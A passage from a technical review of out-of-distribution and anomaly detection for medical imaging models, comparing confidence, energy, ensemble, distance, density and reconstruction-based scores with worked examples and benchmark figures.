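All three scores ignore the overall level of the logits, since softmax does. Logits of 14, 11 and 10 give the same confidence of 0.936 as logits of 4, 1 and 0. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that keeps the level:

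E = −T log(e^(z_1/T) + … + e^(z_K/T))

With T = 1, the energy is −4.07 for the image with logits of 4, 1 and 0, and −14.07 for the image with the higher logits. Higher energy means an image looks less like the training data, so the first image is more suspicious. The logarithm of softmax confidence equals the energy plus the largest logit. That sum is −0.07 for both images, so softmax confidence doesn't reflect the difference in the overall level of their logits.

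Liu and colleagues show the difference on two real images, using a classifier of everyday photographs. One image came from the classifier's own dataset and the other showed a house number. The classifier's confidence was 1.0 for the first and 0.99 for the second, but their energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

The score is based on the idea that training raises the logit of the correct class, and so lowers the energy of images like those in the training set. But the usual training loss depends only on the softmax probabilities, so it is the same for both sets of logits in the example. Ordinary training therefore doesn't directly reward a high overall logit level, and developers need to test whether the level indicates familiarity in their own model. Liu and colleagues also describe extra training that controls the level by penalising training images with energies above one limit and outlier images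 with energies below another. This requires a collection of outliers, and nobody can collect examples of every disease a model might be shown.

### Why confidence can rise on foreign images

The assumption that a model is less confident on OOD images can fail badly. In Gutbrod and colleagues' PhaKIR benchmark, the surgical-instrument classifier's "Grasper" predictions had a mean confidence of 94.04% on EndoSeg18, the pig operations mentioned earlier, compared with 79.07% on ID images.

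To find the cause, Gutbrod and colleagues projected the classifier's features onto a two-dimensional map and found that most EndoSeg18 images lay near the training images of graspers. They suggest that the classifier is biased towards "Grasper" for any instrument that doesn't clearly belong to another class.

This explains the label, but not why the confidence was higher than for real graspers. A likely reason is that the last layer of such a network computes each logit as a weighted sum of the features, so confidence measures how strongly the features favour one class over the others, not how close they are to the features of that class's training images. Suppose the Grasper logit for a real grasper is 1.33 above the logit of the only other plausible class, which gives a confidence of 79%. If a foreign instrument produces the same features at twice the strength, the gap doubles to 2.66 and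 the confidence rises to 93%, even if no training image had features that strong.

The map can't confirm this explanation, because such projections distort distances. The 79% figure is also probably based on few images, since only 40 of the 427 frames in the ID test video show a grasper. But the problem extended beyond one score, with the AUROC on EndoSeg18 averaging 0.34 over all the methods that rely on logits or probabilities. The energy score doesn't avoid the problem, because a large Grasper logit lowers the energy too.

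High confidence on an OOD image isn't always a mistake, however. The same classifier gave its "no instrument" class higher scores on pictures of bowel polyps than on ID images. Only ten of the 1,000 polyp pictures contain an instrument, so "no instrument" was nearly always the right answer. An OOD detection benchmark still counts a miss if the detector accepts such an image.

### Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles

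A single set of logits can't show whether a slightly different model would have given another answer. Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles address this by producing several answers for each image.

Dropout is a training technique that sets randomly chosen features to zero at each step, so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. Developers normally switch it off after training. Monte Carlo dropout, which Gal and Ghahramani introduced in 2016, leaves it on:

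1. Train one network with dropout. According to Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, the chance of dropping a feature is typically between 10% and 50%.
2. Run the same image through the network several times, with a new random choice of dropped features each time.
3. Average the class probabilities from all the runs.
4. Compute the entropy or softmax confidence of the average, or measure how much the runs differ.

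A deep ensemble instead uses separate networks, typically five, with the same architecture and training data but different random starting weights. After training, their weights still differ, but they are usually about equally accurate. Each network processes the image, and the software combines their probabilities as in steps 3 and 4.

The idea behind both methods is that the training data force the runs to give similar answers on familiar images but constrain them much less elsewhere. Wide disagreement should therefore mean that the model lacks the knowledge to settle the question. Researchers call this epistemic uncertainty, as opposed to aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from ambiguous or noisy data. The usual way to separate them starts from the entropy of the averaged probabilities, which represents the total uncertainty. The average entropy of the individual runs represents the data's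 share. What remains is the mutual information, a measure of disagreement:

mutual information = entropy of the average − average entropy

Take two runs of a model with two classes:

| Run 1 | Run 2 | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.99, 0.01 | 0.01, 0.99 | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |

The averaged probabilities are 0.5 and 0.5 in both rows, so softmax confidence is the same for both. The first row could come from an X-ray that fits two diseases equally well. In the second row, each run is nearly certain, but the runs disagree.

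Some versions of dropout lose this information. Gutbrod and colleagues dropped features only just before the last layer, averaged the resulting logits and took the softmax confidence. The last layer is a weighted sum, so averaging over many random sets of dropped features should roughly recover the original logits. The average near-OOD AUROC was 0.530, close to the 0.532 for ordinary softmax confidence.

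### Whether the two kinds of uncertainty can be separated

In practice, the formula separates data ambiguity from missing knowledge less cleanly. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, cites experiments in which the two estimates had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999 across many methods. The estimate of data ambiguity also detected OOD inputs about as well as the estimate of missing knowledge.

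*Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) argues that correlation alone doesn't prove failure. If hard-to-read images are also rare in the training data, both kinds of uncertainty rise together, so correct estimates would also correlate. The objection is fair, but it doesn't help a hospital tell whether more training data would solve its problem. Valdenegro-Toro adds that the estimate of data ambiguity isn't valid for OOD images, because the network learned it from the training data.

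Measuring disagreement between runs can still be worthwhile. *U-SEG* (2026) compared uncertainty methods for outlining objects in images and found that mutual information, a measure of this disagreement, was clearly the best for OOD detection. It also takes almost no extra computation once the runs are done.

Disagreement is not a dependable sign of missing knowledge, though. When Valdenegro-Toro compared methods on a simple curve-fitting task, the ensemble's uncertainty clearly shrank as the training set grew, as it should, but that of Monte Carlo dropout stayed about the same. On a simple classification task, both shrank. Valdenegro-Toro also tested Monte Carlo dropout by showing pictures of clothing to a network trained on handwritten digits. The network's predictions had very low entropy for some of the clothing and high entropy for some ordinary digits.

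### The computing cost

Softmax confidence, entropy, temperature scaling and energy need one network and one run per image. Monte Carlo dropout also needs only one network, but the network must have dropout layers, and computing time grows in proportion to the number of runs per image. An ensemble of five networks takes five times as much computation to train and to run.

Dropout can be slower than an ensemble once the system is in use. In *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation*, Zenk, Zimmerer and colleagues (2024) used ten dropout runs per scan for most of their datasets, compared with five for the ensemble. They recommend dropout as an alternative when training resources are limited.

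Some systems already have an ensemble. In *A Real-World Evaluation of Failure Detection for Liver CT Segmentation*, Bennett, Woodland and colleagues (2026) studied a hospital model made up of five networks, each trained on a different part of the data. All five process every scan to produce the liver outline, so comparing their outputs adds very little work.

### From a map of voxels to one score per scan

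Segmentation models outline organs or tumours by assigning a class to every voxel, the three-dimensional equivalent of a pixel. Each voxel therefore has its own class probabilities and entropy. To decide whether to flag a scan, the software has to reduce these entropies to one number.

The usual score is the average uncertainty over all voxels, which has two weaknesses. A small region of high uncertainty hardly affects the average. The average also tends to be higher for large objects because they have more edge voxels, which are often uncertain because an object's exact boundary is debatable.

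Averaging entropy over a whole scan can give a good segmentation a higher uncertainty score than a bad one. Suppose two scans have a million voxels each. In the first, the model is uncertain about a block of 10 × 10 × 10 voxels, which have an entropy of 0.6, and all other voxels have an entropy of 0. The average is 0.0006. In the second, the model correctly outlines a large organ, 10,000 voxels on its surface have an entropy of 0.3, and the rest have an entropy of 0. The average is 0.003, five times that of the bad segmentation.

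Zenk and colleagues tested two simple remedies. One leaves out a band four voxels wide around the predicted boundary. The other averages uncertainty within blocks measuring 10 voxels along each side and uses the highest block average as the score. The block method would give the first scan a score of 0.6 and the second about 0.03, if the uncertain surface is one voxel thick and fairly flat.

Another remedy is to average only the voxels whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold, but Guarino, Winklmayr and colleagues (2026) point out in *Better than Average* that this score can fall when uncertainty rises. With a threshold of 0.5, for example, one voxel at 0.9 and another at 0.4 give a score of 0.9. If the second voxel rises to 0.6, the score drops to 0.75. In their tests on medical and other images, no method was always best, but the plain average came close to random guessing in six of ten OOD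 comparisons.

Averaging uncertainty within each predicted structure keeps the background from diluting the score. *IMPACT-Seg* (2026) does this for organs on CT and MRI, using either entropy or the share of five networks that disagree with the majority label. But if the model misses an organ entirely, there is no predicted region to average over, so *IMPACT-Seg* counts these failures separately as undetectable.

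### Pairwise Dice

Pairwise Dice measures how closely a model's outlines agree, without using an uncertainty map. Each network in the ensemble, or each dropout run, produces a finished outline. The software computes the Dice score, which measures overlap, for every pair of outlines and averages the results. A low average is a reason to flag the scan. M outlines form M(M − 1)/2 pairs, so five networks give ten. If four networks mark the same 1,000 voxels and the fifth marks only half of them, six pairs have a Dice score of 1 and four have 0.667, for an average of 0.867.

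Voxels that every network labels as background don't enter the calculation, so the amount of background no longer matters. The size of the structure still does, but now smaller structures appear more uncertain. If two networks outline cubes with sides of 10 and 12 voxels around the same centre, their Dice score is 0.73. With sides of 50 and 52 voxels it is 0.94, although the boundaries are equally far apart. A threshold that suits the liver would probably raise too many alarms for a small tumour.

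Large organs can have the opposite problem, where a high Dice score hides an error at the edge. Bennett and colleagues therefore also tried a surface-based version, which measures the share of points on two outlines that lie within 2 mm of each other. It detected faulty liver outlines better than the original.

Both versions depend on the networks making different mistakes. Zenk and colleagues show a kidney CT scan in which the ensemble marked masses outside the kidneys as part of the target. The networks agreed on the wrong region, so pairwise Dice was high and did not reveal the error.

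## Scores from distance to the training data

Distance scores directly measure how closely an image resembles the training data, unlike softmax confidence. They compare the image's features, or sometimes its raw brightness values, with those of the training images. A large distance suggests an OOD input.

### The Mahalanobis score

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, introduced the best-known distance score for neural networks. It takes four steps:

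1. Run every training image through the trained classifier and record its features at one layer, usually the last one before the logits. This gives a list of numbers, z, for each image.
2. For each class c, compute the mean μ_c of these lists and their covariance Σ_c, a table of how much each feature varies and which features vary together.
3. For a new image with features z, compute the distance to each class: d_c = √((z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ_c⁻¹ (z − μ_c))
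4. Use the smallest of these distances as the OOD score.

The inverse covariance Σ_c⁻¹ gives less weight to deviations in directions where the training images vary a lot. Suppose a class has its mean at (0, 0) and two independent features with variances of 9 and 1. An image at (6, 0) has a Mahalanobis distance of √(36/9) = 2, and one at (0, 4) has a distance of √(16/1) = 4. The first image is farther from the mean in Euclidean distance (6 against 4) but closer in Mahalanobis distance, because it is two standard deviations away in the first feature, while the other image is four standard deviations away in the second.

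Many papers leave out the square root, which doesn't change the ranking. Lee and colleagues also pool all classes to estimate a single covariance. Anthony and Kamnitsas (2023) fit a separate covariance for each class, as above, in *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks*. This allows for classes that vary in different ways but leaves fewer images for each estimate.

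The distance can catch some inputs that confidence misses. In the earlier example of the foreign surgical instrument, doubled grasper features raise the classifier's confidence, but they also lie farther from the mean for graspers. Mahalanobis++, a popular variant described in *MahaVar* (2026), loses this advantage because it first scales each image's feature list to a length of 1. The scaling makes the features better fit the bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution the method assumes, but it preserves only the proportions between features, so the foreign instrument scores like an ordinary grasper.

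*Toxicity Assessment in Preclinical Histopathology via Class-Aware Mahalanobis Distance* (2026) uses the same scaling but measures the distance only to the class the model predicted, which allows a separate threshold for each class. The method should also flag an image whose features lie among those of a different class from the one predicted.

### Nearest neighbours, residuals and ViM

The Mahalanobis distance treats each class as a single cloud around its mean, so it can miss out-of-distribution images when a class consists of two groups. Suppose half of a class's training images lie near −5 on some feature and half near 5. An out-of-distribution image at 0 is at the mean and gets a distance of 0, although the nearest training image is about 5 away.

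Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, compare the new image with individual training images. They scale each image's feature vector to length 1, compute the Euclidean distance from the new image to every training image, and use the k-th smallest distance as the score. With 50,000 training images they set k to 50, so a few unusual training images close to an out-of-distribution image can't give it a low score.

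In their main test on everyday photographs, the average FPR@95 was 29% for nearest neighbours and 38% for the Mahalanobis distance. The Mahalanobis distance did better on three of the five OOD datasets but had a worse average because it failed badly on the other two. *COMBOOD* (2026) found nearest neighbours faster and more accurate for both near-OOD and far-OOD images. Which distance works better seems to depend on the images.

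The residual score measures how much of an image's feature vector falls outside the patterns seen in training. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which the training features vary most, and the residual is the length of the part of the vector that remains after removing its components along those directions. If each image has three features and the third is always 0 in training, an image with features (3, 4, 0) has a residual of 0 and one with features (3, 4, 5) has a residual of 5.

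Such a deviation can leave the logits unchanged. ResNet-18 computes 512 features in its last hidden layer, and a two-class version turns them into two logits, so the features can change in at least 510 independent directions without affecting either logit. The residual, however, does not measure how closely the image resembles any particular class.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, combine the two sources of information. They multiply the residual by a constant α and treat the result as the logit of an extra "none of these" class. The constant is the average largest logit of the training images divided by their average residual, which puts both on the same scale. The OOD score is the softmax probability of the extra class. For an image with logits of 4, 1 and 0, it is 0.48 if the scaled residual is 4, and 0.98 if the scaled residual is 8. Ranking images by this probability is equivalent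 to ranking them by

α × residual + E

where E is the energy score with T = 1. A misleadingly large logit lowers E and can cancel out a large residual. Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig (2026), in *MaRS*, found that adding the logits did more harm than good on their medical images, where the average AUROC was 0.85 for a residual score alone and 0.57 for ViM.

### Which layer to measure

A distance score also depends on which layer supplies the features. Lee and colleagues gave pictures of house numbers to a network trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles. At a threshold that accepted 95% of the photographs, the distance at the last hidden layer detected 55% of the house numbers, while a weighted combination of the distances at several layers detected 91%.

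Anthony and Kamnitsas measured the distance after every operation in a ResNet-18. They trained the network to recognise pleural effusion on chest X-rays without pacemakers, tubes or other devices, then tested it on X-rays with pacemakers. In a second experiment, they trained on X-rays of men and tested on X-rays of women.

| OOD films | AUROC, last hidden layer | AUROC, best layer | Best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
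| Pacemakers | 0.571 | 0.751 | After operation 51 |
| Women | 0.556 | 0.722 | After operation 44 |

The last hidden layer probably gave poor results because pacemakers don't help to identify effusion, so the network can discard information about them before that layer. Summing the distances from all layers gave an AUROC of 0.645 for pacemakers, and leaving out the last hidden layer raised it to 0.714.

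The best layer can't be chosen in advance because finding it takes examples of the OOD images. A hospital that had examples of every possible fault could train a classifier on them instead. A layer chosen for one fault may also be wrong for another. When Anthony and Kamnitsas added artificial grey squares or white rings to films, the layer weights that worked best for one shape made detection of the other worse. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection*, found the same with real datasets. The best weights were largest on early layers for some shifts in cell images, on middle layers for some in surgical video and on late layers for everyday photographs. They also differed between two near-OOD collections tested against the same photographs.

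In *Layer Selection in VLMs for Zero-Shot OOD Detection via Multi-Resolution Entropy Estimation*, Rai, Di Salvo and colleagues (2026) tried to choose layers using only ID images. They used medical vision-language models, which can score an image by its similarity to text descriptions of the ID classes. In the model they examined layer by layer, early layers worked best for microscope images and middle layers for brain MRI. Their method picks the combination of layers that produces the most tightly grouped scores for the ID images.

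The method raised one model's AUROC from 0.552 to 1.000 on near-OOD brain scans but lowered another's from 0.527 to 0.364, worse than chance, on near-OOD cell images. Such failures are to be expected, because one can't predict from tightly grouped ID scores where the OOD scores will fall.

Another option is to keep several layers. Anthony and Kamnitsas divided the network into four parts with a detector in each and flagged a film if any detector did. For pacemakers and women together, this reached a balanced accuracy of 71.4%, versus 68.1% for the best weighted combination. But they tuned the four thresholds on the OOD films, so 71.4% is an upper bound. A hospital without such films might set each detector to reject 5% of good images, and the four together could then reject up to 20%.

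Krumpl and colleagues instead join the features from several layers into one list. They compute a Mahalanobis distance along the main directions of variation and multiply it by the squared residual outside them. The method needs no OOD images, and it had the best average AUROC in their tests on medical, industrial and everyday images. The multiplication may be a weakness, because a very small residual can keep the score low even when the distance is large.

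### Intensity histograms

Some shifts are detectable without any neural network. Frolova, Vasiliuk and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Sample-Level Out-of-Distribution Detection on 3D Medical Images*, scored CT and MRI scans by their brightness values alone. Vasiliuk, Frolova and colleagues (2023), in *Limitations of Out-of-Distribution Detection in 3D Medical Image Segmentation*, added a PCA step. The resulting method, Intensity Histogram Features, works as follows:

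1. Convert every scan to the same voxel size, cut off extreme brightness values and rescale the rest to between 0 and 1.
2. Divide this range into bins, for example 150, and record the share of voxels in each bin. The scan is now a list of 150 numbers.
3. Use PCA to shorten the list while keeping 99.99% of the variation among the training scans.
4. Compute the Mahalanobis distance from the mean of the training scans, or the distance to the nearest one.

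Without the third step, the Mahalanobis formula would have to divide by zero, because with 100 training scans and 150 bins, some combinations of bins don't vary at all in the training set.

With chest CT as the training data, the method flagged every head CT at a threshold that accepted 95% of the chest scans. Averaged over CT and MRI tests, the nearest-neighbour version had an FPR@95 of 25%, while the best neural-network method had 31%. This is a poor result for the networks, although the test datasets may have differed from the training data in more than the intended way. For example, the "healthy" brain scans also came from other scanners and lacked the contrast dye used in the training scans.

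The evidence on new CT scanners is contradictory. Frolova and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.994 for distinguishing two collections of chest scans made with different scanners. For the same two collections, Vasiliuk and colleagues found that the method accepted 85% to 88% of the OOD scans (FPR@95). A detector with an FPR@95 of 85% can't have an AUROC above about 0.96, so the choice of metric doesn't explain the difference. Until someone explains it, a hospital shouldn't rely on this method to detect a new CT scanner.

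A histogram also ignores where the voxels are. Turning a scan upside down leaves it unchanged, and a small tumour changes it very little.

### Density models and the likelihood paradox

A more ambitious approach is to train a generative model to estimate the probability density of whole images and flag those with a low density, or likelihood. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found a serious problem with this approach. They trained a model called Glow on the small photographs of animals and vehicles, and it assigned a higher likelihood to the house numbers than to the photographs.

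Likelihoods are in bits per dimension, where lower means more likely. New photographs from the collection used for training averaged 3.464, and house numbers averaged 2.389. Each picture consists of 3,072 numbers, so the gap is about 3,300 bits per picture. Two other types of generative model also wrongly assigned higher likelihood to the house numbers, but a Glow model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihood to the photographs.

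*Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) notes that the problem arises particularly when the foreign images are simpler than the training images. Suppose, for example, that the training images are pure noise, with 10,000 pixels that each vary independently around mid-grey with a variance of 1. The most likely image is uniform grey, because grey is the most likely value for every pixel. Yet nearly every training image is at a distance of about 100 from it, because the 10,000 small deviations add up. The grey image therefore has a higher density than any training image, even though it looks like none of them.

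This also happens with medical images. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* reports that Glow's likelihood had an average AUROC of 0.354, well below chance, at detecting images from other datasets, mostly of a different modality.

*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) proposes one of several repairs, which is to test whether an image's likelihood is typical of ID images. The test flags likelihoods that are suspiciously high as well as those that are suspiciously low. It would catch the grey image, and it solved several of the difficult cases from 2018, but it can't catch foreign images whose likelihood falls in the normal range.

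*Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models* (2019) examines a different remedy, changing a generative model's simple "prior" distribution. It also describes outlier exposure, which trains the model to give selected foreign images a low likelihood but requires a suitable collection of such images. In the medical tests, a typicality score based on how steeply the likelihood changes around an image raised the average AUROC from 0.354 to 0.862.

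### Diffusion trajectories

*Diffusion Trajectories* also relies on this steepness. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, and in doing so learns which direction of change would make an image more probable at each noise level. The detector moves a new image towards pure noise in five steps, and the network estimates this direction at each step. The OOD score combines the sum of the five estimates with the sum of their changes from step to step. The detector flags an image if its score is unusual compared with those of ID validation images.

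The method takes 55 milliseconds on a powerful graphics card, compared with 940 for a diffusion method, because it doesn't rebuild the image. One trained network can also work on several kinds of image, with only the final comparison adjusted to the new ID images. For unfamiliar types of blood cell, a network trained on tissue slides had an AUROC of 0.896, slightly better than the 0.886 of one trained on blood cells. Training on everyday photographs gave only 0.597, and pooling all the colour medical datasets also did worse, at 0.775. All the tests used images of 128 by 128 pixels, so the results may not carry over to findings that are visible only at full resolution.

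### Comparing images without sharing the training data

Nearest-neighbour scores need the training images' features wherever the model runs, but the developer may be unable to send these to a hospital for legal or commercial reasons. *DIsoN* (Wagner, Saha and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to compare a new image with the training images without moving either.

One method trains a network to tell the new image apart from the training images and counts the rounds this takes. An image with something foreign in it should be easy to separate, so fewer rounds make the image more suspicious. The network starts with the diagnostic model's features and a new yes-or-no output. In each round, the hospital trains one copy to answer "yes" to the new image, and the developer trains another to answer "no" to the training images. The two copies are then averaged, with a weight of 0.8 for the developer's.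 Training stops once the network consistently recognises the new image and gets at least 85% of the training images right.

The network could memorise the new image, which would make every image easy to separate from the training images. Random crops, flips and similar changes during training make memorising harder. On skin images, these changes raised the AUROC by almost 14 percentage points. Comparing the image only with training images of its predicted class improved results further on average.

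For unseen pacemakers, the AUROC was 0.839, compared with 0.555 for the Mahalanobis distance. The Mahalanobis result is close to what Anthony and Kamnitsas found at the last hidden layer, so using a better layer would probably have narrowed the gap. The main drawback is speed, since each image takes between 40 seconds and 4 minutes. At that rate, 500 X-rays would take at least five and a half hours if processed one at a time. The hospital also has to exchange network parameters with the developer for every image. Wagner and colleagues present this as a way to protect privacy, but an update computed from a single patient's image might reveal something about that image.

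### Distances on foundation-model features

A foundation model is a large network trained on a broad collection of images for general use. Its features are attractive for OOD detection because the model was not trained for a single diagnosis, so it is less likely to discard information about something like a pacemaker. MaRS, a method from Di Salvo and colleagues, uses such features without retraining the model and needs no diagnostic labels.

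MaRS trains an autoencoder, a small network that compresses the features of ID images to 128 numbers and then tries to restore them. The difference between the original and restored features is again a residual. MaRS computes the residual's Mahalanobis distance rather than its length, so an error counts for more in a direction where the autoencoder is usually accurate. With the variances of 9 and 1 from the earlier example, an error of 3 adds 1 to the squared distance in the first direction and 9 in the second. Using the Mahalanobis distance instead of the length raised the average AUROC from 0.816 to 0.860.

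The advantage over Mahalanobis++, which had 0.853, is much less certain. Di Salvo and colleagues call it statistically significant, but they counted three training runs on each of five test sets as separate pairs, even though Mahalanobis++ gives the same result in every run. Mahalanobis++ was marginally ahead on two of the five sets. The main appeal of MaRS is that it does about as well without labels.

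Results varied far more between test sets than between these two methods. MaRS recognised children's chest X-rays as OOD with an AUROC of 0.940 when the ID data were adult chest X-rays. Its AUROC was only 0.592 when the ID data were one group of skin lesions and the OOD data were lesions of pigment-producing cells, and none of the other eight methods did better on that test.

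## Finding anomalies in brain MRI by reconstructing healthy anatomy

MaRS scores an image by how badly a small network restores its features. An older family of methods does the same with the image itself. A network learns to reproduce scans of healthy brains, and the software suspects disease wherever the network fails to reproduce a new scan. Nobody has to collect or outline examples of disease, so in principle the method could find diseases that nobody thought to look for. It has four steps:

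1. Train a network to reconstruct scans of healthy people, usually one slice at a time.
2. Give it a new scan, x, and obtain its reconstruction, x̂.
3. Compute the difference r = |x − x̂| at every voxel. The result is called an anomaly map.
4. Mark every voxel where r exceeds a threshold.

Suppose healthy tissue has a brightness of 0.5 and a lesion 0.9. If the network replaces the lesion with healthy tissue, the difference r between the scan and the reconstruction is 0.4 inside the lesion. If the network is wrong by at most 0.05 elsewhere, any threshold between 0.05 and 0.4 outlines the lesion exactly.

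Real results are far from that. *Unsupervised Deep Generative Models for Anomaly Detection in Neuroimaging* (Mahé, Bannier and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 33 studies and found Dice scores of roughly 0.30 to 0.75 against expert-drawn outlines. No type of network was consistently best. Several studies had picked the threshold that gave the highest Dice score on the test scans, which nobody could do for a new patient.

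### Three networks and their losses

An autoencoder has an encoder that compresses the image into a short code and a decoder that rebuilds the image from it. In Baur, Denner and colleagues (2020), *Autoencoders for Unsupervised Anomaly Segmentation in Brain MR Images*, the standard version turns a slice of 16,384 pixels into 128 numbers. Training minimises the total difference between the slice and its reconstruction:

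L = Σ|x − x̂|

The hope is that a code learned from healthy brains has no way to describe a lesion.

A variational autoencoder (VAE) produces a mean and a variance for each number in the code, and the decoder works from a random sample. The loss gains a second term:

L = Σ|x − x̂| + λ D(q‖p)

Here q is the distribution of codes that the encoder produces for the image, p is a standard bell-shaped distribution, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far q is from p. The weight λ sets the balance between the two terms. The extra term makes the encoder less likely to give an image a very unusual code.

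A trained VAE can also restore a scan step by step instead of reconstructing it in a single pass. The software starts with the scan and alters it gradually, balancing how similar it stays to the original against how typical its latent code is of healthy brains. It then subtracts the altered scan from the original.

To train a diffusion model, the software mixes a healthy image x_0 with random noise ε,

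x_t = √a_t · x_0 + √(1 − a_t) · ε

where a_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step t increases. The network sees x_t and t, and its loss is the squared error of its guess at the noise, ‖ε − ε̂‖². To check a new scan, the software adds a moderate amount of noise and lets the network remove it. Ideally the noise drowns out the lesion and the network fills in healthy tissue.

### Blurring healthy tissue or copying the lesion

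A weak network can't reproduce the fine folds of a patient's brain, so the anomaly map shows false positives along healthy edges. A strong network reproduces the folds but may also reproduce the lesion. In the example above, a network that copies three quarters of the lesion's extra brightness leaves a difference of only 0.1, which is hard to distinguish from the errors caused by blurred edges.

Pinon, Trombetta and Lartizien (2025), in *OCSVM-Guided Representation Learning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, point out that autoencoders and diffusion models face the same problem. Compressing the image more in an autoencoder, or adding more noise in a diffusion model, removes more of the lesion but also more of the patient's own anatomy.

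Baur and colleagues made the first broad comparison of autoencoder methods. They trained the networks on scans of 110 healthy people from one scanner, using the same basic architecture wherever possible. The scans were FLAIR images, a type of MRI on which many lesions look bright. The table gives the best Dice score that any threshold could achieve on each test set, for people with multiple sclerosis (MS) or a brain tumour:

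| Method | MS, same scanner | Tumour, same scanner | MS, Ljubljana | MS, Johns Hopkins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, 128 numbers | 0.389 | 0.299 | 0.271 | 0.185 |
| Autoencoder, 8,192 numbers | 0.231 | 0.295 | 0.154 | 0.106 |
| VAE | 0.469 | 0.441 | 0.323 | 0.257 |
| VAE with restoration | 0.495 | 0.537 | 0.333 | 0.272 |
| f-AnoGAN | 0.489 | 0.447 | 0.283 | 0.342 |

(f-AnoGAN uses a generative adversarial network, the type that Karimi and colleagues used for chest films.)

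The autoencoder with the larger code reconstructed the images most accurately but was the worst detector, because it also reproduced the lesions. On the first MS set, the VAE's average error was about twice that autoencoder's on healthy tissue but four times as large on lesions. Detection depends on the gap between the errors on lesions and on healthy tissue, and that gap can be wider when the reconstruction is less accurate.

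Baur and colleagues rank restoration with a VAE first, although it takes several minutes per scan. With a threshold chosen on three other MS patients, its average Dice score was 0.404 on the first MS set and 0.203 on the Ljubljana set. These scores are lower than those in the table partly because they are averaged over patients instead of pooling all voxels, but the difference still shows how much the table's scores depend on choosing thresholds using the ground truth.

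The type of noise also matters. *Denoising Autoencoders for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Brain MRI* (2022) describes an autoencoder that learns to remove coarse, blotchy noise without compressing the image. It kept fine detail and still beat VAEs at finding tumours.

### The bright-voxel baseline

If lesions are bright on FLAIR scans, one could find them by marking the bright voxels. *Challenging Current Semi-Supervised Anomaly Segmentation Methods for Brain MRI* (Meissen, Kaissis and Rueckert, 2021) does this without any training. The method evens out the contrast of each scan, applies one threshold per dataset and discards clusters of fewer than 20 voxels.

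They compared the results with those of Baur and colleagues and with a much larger model from *Unsupervised Brain Anomaly Detection and Segmentation with Transformers* (2021). That model learned from 15,000 FLAIR scans and flags parts of an image that it considers improbable. All the Dice scores below use the best threshold for the test set:

| Test scans | Bright voxels | Best trained model in the comparison |
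|---|---|---|
| MS, Ljubljana, most of the brain | 0.374 | 0.333 (VAE with restoration) |
| MS, Johns Hopkins, most of the brain | 0.431 | 0.342 (f-AnoGAN) |
| MS, Ljubljana, four slices | 0.613 | 0.465 (transformer) |
| White matter lesions, four slices | 0.557 | 0.441 (transformer) |
| Tumour, four slices | 0.738 | 0.759 (transformer) |

Small differences in score mean little here, because Meissen and colleagues took the trained models' scores from the original papers and the images were not prepared identically. But a method that uses no knowledge of anatomy should have scored clearly lower than the trained models. Meissen and colleagues suspect that the trained models had not really learned normal anatomy and found lesions mostly because lesions were bright in the input. For MS, Baur and colleagues had in fact kept only the voxels that were brighter in the input than in the reconstruction.

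The baseline can't find dark lesions or shrunken tissue. Evening out the contrast also turns each voxel's brightness into roughly its rank within the brain, so a fixed threshold marks about the same share of every brain, healthy or not, before the small clusters are removed. This makes the baseline nearly useless for deciding who is ill, though it can outline a lesion in someone known to be ill.

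Newer models have outperformed the baseline in at least one setting. Kafee Hernashki and Chatterjee (2026), in *MIRTO*, trained four recent methods on healthy T2 scans and tested them on 312 people with brain tumours. With every method allowed an average of 20 cm³ of false alarms per scan, all four had Dice scores 0.10 to 0.46 higher than a threshold on T2 brightness. Three also scored higher than a threshold on FLAIR brightness, even though the models were given no FLAIR scans. This doesn't establish whether newer models also beat the baseline for MS, where its lead was largest.

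### A benchmark with nearly 3,000 healthy brains

Frotscher, Baumgartner and Wolfers (2025), in *Deep Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Brain Imaging*, ran a much larger comparison. They trained models on 2,976 T1 and 2,972 T2 scans from six scanners, all of healthy people aged 6 to 89. The 2,221 T1 and 1,262 T2 test scans came from healthy people and patients with stroke, tumours, MS or white matter lesions. The text mentions six trained models, but the tables cover eight methods, of which four reconstruct the image and four work with features.

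They report Dice scores from about 0.03 to 0.65. They also measured each method with two thresholds, one tuned on the test set and one fixed beforehand on about 92 validation scans. The table gives both for four of the methods, tuned first:

| Test scans | Disyre | ANDi | FAE | PatchCore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour, T2 | 0.646 / 0.645 | 0.453 / 0.425 | 0.467 / 0.467 | 0.372 / 0.372 |
| Tumour, T1 | 0.274 / 0.264 | 0.265 / 0.232 | 0.437 / 0.437 | 0.334 / 0.321 |
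| Stroke, T1, familiar scanners | 0.434 / 0.432 | 0.285 / 0.281 | 0.183 / 0.183 | 0.186 / 0.148 |
| Stroke, T1, new scanners | 0.386 / 0.384 | 0.209 / 0.209 | 0.167 / 0.166 | 0.165 / 0.149 |
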